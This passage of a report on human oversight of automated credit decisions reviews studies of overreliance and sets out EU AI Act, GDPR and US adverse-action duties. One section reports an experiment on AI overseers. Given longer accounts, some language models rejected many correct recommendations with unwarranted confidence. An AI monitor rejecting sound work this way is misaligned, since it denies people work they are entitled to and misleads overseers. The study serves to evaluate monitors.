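When the model classified a statement as a lie, participants moved the verdict an average of 19.4 points towards "true", compared with only 5.3 points towards "lie" when it classified a statement as true. They moved lie verdicts further when the model was more confident. Part of that trend may come from the scale, because a verdict of −45 leaves far more room to move up than down. But a verdict of +45 leaves just as much room to move down, so the scale doesn't explain why participants moved lie verdicts further than truth verdicts.

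These corrections made the results worse. With the 89% model, participants' verdicts had an AUROC (the ranking measure used earlier for confidence scores) of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the model alone. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and that accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences. Participants also overestimated their ability to detect lies.

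This seems more relevant to a fraud alert than to a default risk of 23%, which isn't an accusation. If the lender adds a fraud detector, it should check whether employees dismiss correct alerts as well as whether they accept false ones.

### Evidence from clinicians

Most tests with professionals come from medicine. In a trial published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. According to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Patient Safety Learning's summary of the trial, a standard AI model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not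 restore the lost accuracy.

The explanations had made the fault visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A list of the factors behind a prediction can thus expose a bad model to an engineer looking for faults but fail to warn a clinician diagnosing a patient.

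*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Including an explanation or a confidence score in the display made no significant difference.

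Helpful and harmful displays can cancel out in that average, as the parts of the fact-checking display did, so it doesn't prove that all displays are equally good. The stronger finding is that combinations beat both parties when people outperformed the AI, and fell short of the AI when it outperformed people. For example, people classified bird photographs with 81% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the combination only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

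The lender's employee probably can't estimate default risk better than credit model 5.1, but can notice that €640 a week isn't €2,560 a month, or that page 2 mentions a hospital stay. Reviewers should be asked to make the second kind of judgment.

### Newer studies with professionals

A study of radiologists appears to contradict the fact-checking study. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

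GPT-4 itself was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, though, getting 80% of the cases right, compared with 75% with the plain diagnosis and 65% with the top item on its list. When the researchers looked only at cases where the AI's output was equally right or equally wrong in all three forms, the reasoning had no significant benefit. That comparison is inconclusive because it leaves out many of the cases where the AI could have made a difference.

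Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors, but their figures on wrong advice give little support to this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the plain diagnosis, and 80.0% with the ranked list of possible diagnoses. The list may have looked like careful work because doctors normally consider several diagnoses.

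The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing an AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Routing has better support in studies of professionals. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* evaluated ways of dividing chest X-rays between physicians and an AI model. Physicians were more accurate on cases where the model had low confidence, and the model was often more accurate on cases where the physicians were unsure. Having the model read first and pass its low-confidence cases to physicians worked better than using either alone.

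These medical experiments used selected cases with known answers, so they can't show what happens over months in a busy office. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a field study that gives some idea, Stevenson's 2018 work on Kentucky, where judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A lender that measures its employees' reliance on a tool in the first month may get a different result a year later.

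### When the reviewer is an AI system

Organisations also use one AI system to check another, and give the checking system an account of how the first reached its answer. The September 2026 experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* tested whether such an account changes the checking system's verdict. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements. In each of 19 tasks, the recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one requirement, and the customer reviews shown always contained the evidence of any violation.

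The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same and varied the account. They used four conditions: no account, a four-step summary, a detailed walk through each requirement, and a detailed account with an added claim that one requirement had been verified. That claim was false when the recommendation broke the requirement. They also varied whether each review included the name of its restaurant. This produced 4,551 usable judgments.

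To separate ability from suspicion, the study uses two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of flawed recommendations that the overseer rejects, and F is the share of correct ones that it wrongly rejects. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the overseer is better at telling flawed recommendations from correct ones. A lower c means it is more willing to reject recommendations, whether flawed or correct.

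The overseers caught almost every error, with or without an account. But as the account grew from nothing to its fullest form, the share of correct recommendations that they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. The average d′ hardly changed, from 2.42 to 2.68, while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The overseers had become more suspicious, not less able. Three of them account for most of the shift:

| Correct recommendations wrongly rejected | No account, reviews unnamed | Fullest account, reviews unnamed | No account, reviews named | Fullest account, reviews named |
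|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two overseers, both Claude Opus models, changed much less. Without restaurant names, about 60% of the reasons for wrong rejections were that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Naming the restaurants eliminated that complaint, but a longer account still made the three models in the table reject more correct work. Some of them counted a requirement as failed when no review confirmed it.

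A confidence threshold would not have flagged the worst of these errors, because Qwen's average confidence was nearly the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4%) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9%).

This result is the opposite of the crowd workers' overreliance, but the experiments aren't directly comparable. The overseers always had the decisive evidence in front of them, and no people judged the same recommendations. A longer account might still hide an error that is harder to find. Within these limits, the study suggests that a lender using an AI system to check summaries should name the document and applicant beside every passage, keep the account short, and test the overseer on correct summaries as well as faulty ones. People have to spend time rechecking summaries that are wrongly rejected. With the study's figures and equal numbers of good and bad recommendations,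 a detailed account would be worth having only if a missed error did about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

### Four remedies

Making people judge a case before they see the AI's answer is the best-known remedy for overreliance. Jain and colleagues did not test it, but cite 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that it can help. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes such measures as deliberate friction that encourages critical thinking, and warns that many remedies assume users know their own limits. The quiz experts all answered first, so their low rate of overreliance is encouraging but doesn't establish what they would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first. Their results also reveal a risk that people who have committed to a wrong answer will hold on to it once an AI agrees.

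The support for showing evidence before a verdict comes mainly from crowd workers. The display that helped them in the fact-checking study contained no verdict, and the researchers did not test whether it would still help if a verdict followed. The quiz study adds correlational support from experienced players. The radiologists were professionals, but they saw the reasoning together with a diagnosis, so their results don't test this order either.

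Planting known errors means putting cases with a known fault into the normal queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. *Beyond Accuracy* used this method to measure AI overseers. Researchers have also planted faults in explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes ten cases in which clinicians unknowingly received an AI's insulin dose with a false explanation, made by shuffling the inputs and their contributions. These methods measure attention but don't show that planted errors improve it.

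Planted errors might improve review because they provide feedback. The quiz teams could see which agents had been right, and their rate of correct choices between conflicting answers rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Loan employees get no such feedback, since they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. With a planted error, they could find out the same day whether they were right. The lender must remove these cases before anyone sends a letter. It should also plant correct outputs that look odd, or employees may learn to reject anything unusual. It should avoid judging individuals on a few cases, because someone who catches 16 errors out of 20 could plausibly have a true rate from 58% to 92%.

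Limiting the caseload gives people time to use what is on the screen. None of the experiments above compared different caseloads, but workers in the fact-checking study rated about 25 sentences an hour in the first round and a group average of 13 in the last, when they were more accurate. Extra time may explain some of the improvement that Jain and colleagues attribute to practice. An employee who spends 48 seconds on each refusal gets through 75 an hour. The tasks are too different for the lender to copy the crowd workers' pace, but it could plant errors at several caseloads and see at which caseload employees start to miss more of them.

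### A display for the loan employee

For the refused loan, the lender could use a screen with three steps.

| Step | On the screen | What the employee does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the evidence | The application, with €640 a week beside the €2,560 a month that the model used; both pages of the bank letter | Confirms or corrects each input, and records whether the letter gives grounds for an exception |
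| 2. See the AI's output | The default risk of 23%, the range of 17% to 30%, the 20% line and a note that the lender has no repayment data above it; the summary, with a quotation and page number for each statement and the label "covers page 1 of 2" | Compares the output with the judgment from step 1 |
| 3. Decide | The employee's first judgment beside the proposed refusal | Confirms, overturns or refers the case, and explains any change of mind |

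In step 1, the employee answers questions about the income and the letter, where a person can find errors that the model can't. The employee doesn't estimate the default risk, because they would probably do worse than the model and might then defend their guess. If the employee corrects the income, the software recalculates the score before showing it in step 2.

The best fact-checking display left out the AI's verdict. This screen can't, because the employee needs the score to apply the lender's rule, but it can at least delay showing it. The list of drivers and the language model's stated reasoning stay behind a link, because the fullest display harmed practised crowd workers' performance and the radiologists' benefit from reasoning may have come from better diagnoses instead. The label on the summary should make it harder to mistake agreement for confirmation, since a matching summary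 adds almost nothing if the employee has also read only page 1.

The decision record should keep each employee's judgment before and after seeing the system's output, with the time of each. The lender can then count how often employees abandon a sound judgment and how often they ignore a correct output, at least for planted cases and for errors the lender later confirms.

The extra steps take time, so the lender might reserve them for scores whose range crosses the refusal line and for a random sample of the rest. It should also test the screen before adopting it, since no experiment has tested this combination on loan staff. Half the employees, chosen at random, could use the new screen for a month while the others keep the old one, with the same planted errors in both queues. The lender would compare the errors caught, the correct outputs rejected and the time per case, then repeat the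 test after six months, when the new screen has become routine.

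## What the law requires to be recorded and explained

The lender can design its screens and logs largely as it likes, but the law sets some minimum requirements. In the EU, the AI Act regulates the system, and the GDPR gives applicants rights over their personal data. US credit law focuses on the reasons a lender gives for a refusal. For the loan refused on 3 March 2026, the applicant's most useful right may be the GDPR right to see the figures the lender used.

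### The AI Act's main duties

The AI Act puts its strictest operating duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, so it covers credit model 5.1. The language model that summarised the bank letter is a less certain case, because the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for an assessment, unless they profile people.

The table assumes that the lender (the deployer) bought the credit model from a seller (the provider).

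| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | The seller builds logging into the credit model |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that help the deployer interpret outputs and logs | The lender learns how accurate the scores are and what can make them less accurate |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | The employee can overturn the proposed refusal |
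| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs it controls for at least six months | The seller keeps any logs on its own servers |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent reviewers, monitoring, and keeping the logs it controls for at least six months | The lender trains the employee, keeps its logs and tells applicants that it uses the system |
| 86 | Deployer | An explanation for a person whom the decision affects | The lender answers the applicant |

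### What the log and the instructions must contain

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. The logs are for identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. These uses all concern the system's general behaviour. Answering an individual applicant's complaint is not one of them, although the same logs may help with it.

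The Act's only itemised minimum log is for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those systems must record:

- when each use started and ended
- the database they searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Even this list omits the software version and the strength of the match. There is no such list for credit models, and Article 12 doesn't mention confidence or the factors behind a score. A seller could argue that a log of errors, unusual inputs and version changes is enough, even if it doesn't show what raised one applicant's score. What sellers must log therefore depends largely on the technical standards, which are unfinished.

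Article 13 comes closer to what a reviewer needs. The seller's instructions must state the accuracy the lender can expect and the known circumstances that may affect it. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A seller whose model can't explain its scores might argue it has nothing to describe. The article's first paragraph limits that argument by requiring the system to be transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It does not specify whether this requires a list of the factors behind each refusal.

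Article 26 requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that they are "relevant and sufficiently representative", but this does not ensure that they are accurate. The income of €2,560 is relevant to a loan application but wrong because of the faulty pay conversion. The GDPR's separate requirement that personal data be accurate fits this error better.

### Six months is only a minimum

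The AI Act requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months seems too short for a credit model, because borrowers can default years after a loan begins. Under the six-month minimum alone, the lender could have deleted the logs of 3 March in early September 2026, and an investigator would have found none a year after the refusal. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must instead keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires, so that law would usually set the retention period. Data protection law can also change the period.

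Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control. If the seller runs the model on its own servers, the lender may have no logs to keep. The seller would have to keep its own logs, but neither article gives the lender a right to a copy.

A retention policy is also weak evidence that the logs still exist. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have such policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The lender could check this by asking an employee to find the complete record of one randomly chosen refusal.

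### What the 2026 deferral changed

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date for Annex III systems, including credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I) is 2 August 2028. The legislators attributed the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

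The deferral covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26. Article 86 is in another chapter, and the Omnibus did not amend or postpone it, so it began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists that date as unchanged.

It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet, because the text supports two readings. The article applies to decisions based on high-risk systems in Annex III, but legislators postponed the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that its credit model won't legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the legislators chose which articles to delay and did not include Article 86.

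Another provision could exempt the lender for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that was already in use before the new start date only if its design changes significantly from then on. The exemption covers "this Regulation", not just the postponed sections, so it appears to include Article 86. If the lender keeps credit model 5.1 unchanged, it might never owe these logs or explanations under the Act. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

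Retraining the model on new loans may or may not count as a significant change. The lender would need its version history to show what changed and when, so it has a legal reason to keep that history even before the logging duties apply.

The applicant refused on 3 March 2026 gets nothing from these provisions, because none of them applied on that day.

### The explanation in Article 86

An applicant who is refused later could use Article 86 of the EU AI Act to ask the lender to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only if the decision has legal effects on the applicant or affects them to a similar degree, and the applicant considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

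The lender might answer that the software proposed a refusal because the risk was 23%, above the 20% limit, and that an employee confirmed the refusal. This describes the system's role but gives the applicant little to challenge. A fuller answer would add that the missed payment and the income raised the risk score most. The article does not state whether those factors are "main elements".

Recital 171, part of the Act's introductory text, supports the fuller answer because it says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* prints the recital and the article together. The recital refers to decisions based "mainly" on an AI output, but the article omits "mainly". Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. Even under the recital's narrower wording, the lender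 would struggle to show that this refusal rested mainly on human judgment, since its employee spent 48 seconds on the case and never opened the letter.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant has to look first at the GDPR.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet.

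The agency sent her a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this score indicated very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. The explanation therefore could not account for the refusal.

The Austrian court's expert wanted the agency to give the woman it had scored her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

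The Court of Justice instead requires the agency to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and contest the result. The agency must do this even if the calculation is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not use either.

An investigator can still use the formula, so the lender should keep it in its records and write a separate explanation for the applicant.

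The Court suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The small loan model's counterfactual about one fewer missed payment is an explanation of this kind. The Court did not require such explanations or hold that they are always enough. The explanation must describe what the lender actually applied, so the counterfactual must be tested on the model version that made the decision.

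### Access to the data themselves

The applicant refused on 3 March might learn from a list of drivers that income counted against them, but not that the lender used the wrong income. The Court treats checking the data separately, under the general right of access in the opening words of Article 15, which applies whether or not the decision is automated. If the lender discloses the €2,560, the applicant can compare it with their pay of €640 a week and ask for a correction.

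This works only if the lender stored the converted figure as well as the application form. Data the lender generated, such as the 23%, can also be personal data that the applicant may see.

The right to an explanation of the logic is narrower, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and an employee confirmed this one. The *SCHUFA* judgment treats an agency's scoring as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on the score, but this lender calculates the score itself. The unopened letter and the 48 seconds would still help the applicant argue that the employee's confirmation was a formality. If the log showed that the employee had read both pages and considered an exception, it would help the lender argue the opposite. The log of human actions can therefore affect which rights the applicant has.

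### Trade secrets and long disputes

A company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by calling its method a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court held that the company must give the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

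If the seller of credit model 5.1 considers the model's weights secret, the lender could ask the authority not to disclose them to the applicant. The lender would still have to give the authority what it has, but it may not have the weights if it rents the model.

The case also shows how long evidence may have to last. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR, and the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years later. Logs that a company kept for only six months would have been gone long before then, unless someone had preserved them because of the dispute.

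### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

If the same loan were refused in the United States, the applicant would not have to show that the decision was automated to get an explanation. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires creditors to give specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell applicants that they may ask for them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* lists a 30-day deadline for the refusal notice when an applicant completes an application after a request for missing information.

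The employee's recorded reason, "Above threshold, no grounds for an exception", would not be enough. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that a creditor can't cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score as the reason. The lender would have to name factors such as income or the missed payment.

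But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. In the official example, the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lender could therefore lawfully write "income" and leave the applicant unaware of the €2,560. On this point the duty is weaker than the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, although it covers refusals by people as well as by software.

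The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons in its official interpretation, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. To choose reasons from a credit score, a creditor may compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. As in the small loan model, changing the comparison group can change the main factor, so two creditors using the same model could lawfully give the same person different reasons. A reader of the record therefore needs to know which comparison the creditor made.

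Regulation B generally requires creditors to keep a consumer's application, and the recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant, which is more than four times the AI Act's minimum retention period.

### The withdrawn US guidance

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that creditors must give specific reasons even if their algorithm is hard to understand. A later circular, 2023-03, warned them not to pick a reason from the CFPB's sample form unless it was the real one.

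The CFPB withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second among the withdrawn documents. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that the CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

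Lenders must still give specific reasons because the withdrawal did not repeal Regulation B, but it is now harder to predict how strictly the CFPB will apply that duty to machine learning. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. A judge might find the documents' reasoning persuasive, although the CFPB no longer endorses it.

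### Bank supervisors' rules on models

US bank regulators also issued new guidance in April 2026 on how banks should manage model risk. It reportedly excludes generative and agentic AI. If so, it would cover the credit model but not the language model that received only half the bank letter. The lender would still have to give reasons for the refusal.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, has revised its model-risk guideline, E-23. The new version takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers models that use AI, from design to retirement. A supervisor could use the documents produced under it to see how a bank tested its credit model and who approved it. The guideline protects the institution's soundness and does not itself give an applicant who is refused credit a right to an explanation.

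### Whether a compliant log supports oversight

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* proposes a test for whether a record can establish a legally important fact about particular events. The record must show each event's legal category and the relation on which the fact depends, such as who had authority at the time. A log can therefore fail the test even if every entry is labelled with its legal category.

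Suppose a court asks whether a person could have stopped the refusal. The lender's log records that employee 117 confirmed it at 10:51:50, but not whether a credit officer had the power to overturn a refusal or could only refer it to a manager. Even if the log were complete by its own rules and protected against later changes, the court couldn't answer the question from it.

The argument is only that such findings need these features, not that the features are enough for good oversight or that Article 12 requires them. It leaves out explainability and fairness because they aren't yes-or-no facts about particular events, so a record could pass the test without showing what led to the 23%.

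The claim is also partly true by definition, because the paper assumes a log that contains nothing about authority and then shows that nobody can learn about authority from it. Its practical importance depends on how little real logs record. The paper describes a planned experiment but reports no results yet. One group of experts would judge cases from such a log, a second would also see how the events were connected, and a third would see both the connections and the legal categories. If the first group did as well as the third on questions about relations, the test would be false or trivial in that setting.

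An organisation chart doesn't prove that oversight happened, according to the IAPP article. The lender needs to name the reviewer and record what that person may decide, what should make them intervene and where they can send a difficult case.

### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 addresses overreliance more directly than most laws do. The provider must supply the system so that reviewers can "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. But awareness may not change decisions. A provider could display "Do not rely on this score alone" above every refusal, and a reviewer could read the warning, believe it and still confirm the refusal after 48 seconds.

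The duty also falls first on the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of overreliance. The lender sets the caseload, decides whether the letter appears on the screen and judges employees on their speed. Article 26 requires it to ensure that reviewers have competence, training, authority and "necessary support", but doesn't set a time per case or require a test of how often reviewers accept wrong outputs. The Omnibus also softened the Act's separate rule on staff knowledge of AI. The original text required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, but they must now take measures to support its development.

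A warning alone would probably not satisfy Article 14. The article requires that people can oversee the system effectively, interpret its output correctly and override it, and that the safeguards match the risks. A regulator could reasonably argue that a screen showing half a letter prevents correct interpretation. A stronger criticism is that the article refers to reviewers' awareness when it could have required evidence of their performance, such as the share of planted errors they catch. It also mentions only overreliance, although the experiment with accusations of lying showed that people can reject correct outputs too.

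For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A second employee checking a bank letter could catch a page the first didn't read, but if both saw only the same incomplete summary, they would probably both miss what it left out.

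### When the lender lacks the evidence

Article 86 requires the lender to explain the decision to the applicant, even though the seller may hold the model, its documentation and some of its logs. The lender can explain its 20% threshold and what its employee did, but it may be unable to explain why the score was 23% or to rerun version 5.1 with the correct income.

The phone customer's case avoided this problem because the claim was against the credit agency that had produced the assessment. In *SCHUFA*, the Court treated the scoring itself as the decision partly because a lender that receives a score generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it. That solution is less helpful when the lender runs a bought model itself, because the lender then produces the score from the applicant's data.

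Article 25 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system's provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But the agreement serves the provider, not a lender that buys the finished system, so the lender would have to negotiate its own right to explanations, old model versions and logs before signing the purchase contract.

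Public authorities can obtain more than an applicant can. Under the amended Article 77, a body that enforces equality law can request documents from the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks AI systems on the market. Where necessary, that regulator must ask the provider or deployer for them. The equality body could then compare refusals across thousands of applicants, which an individual with one letter could not do. But it couldn't recover the income figure the model used on 3 March if neither company had recorded it.
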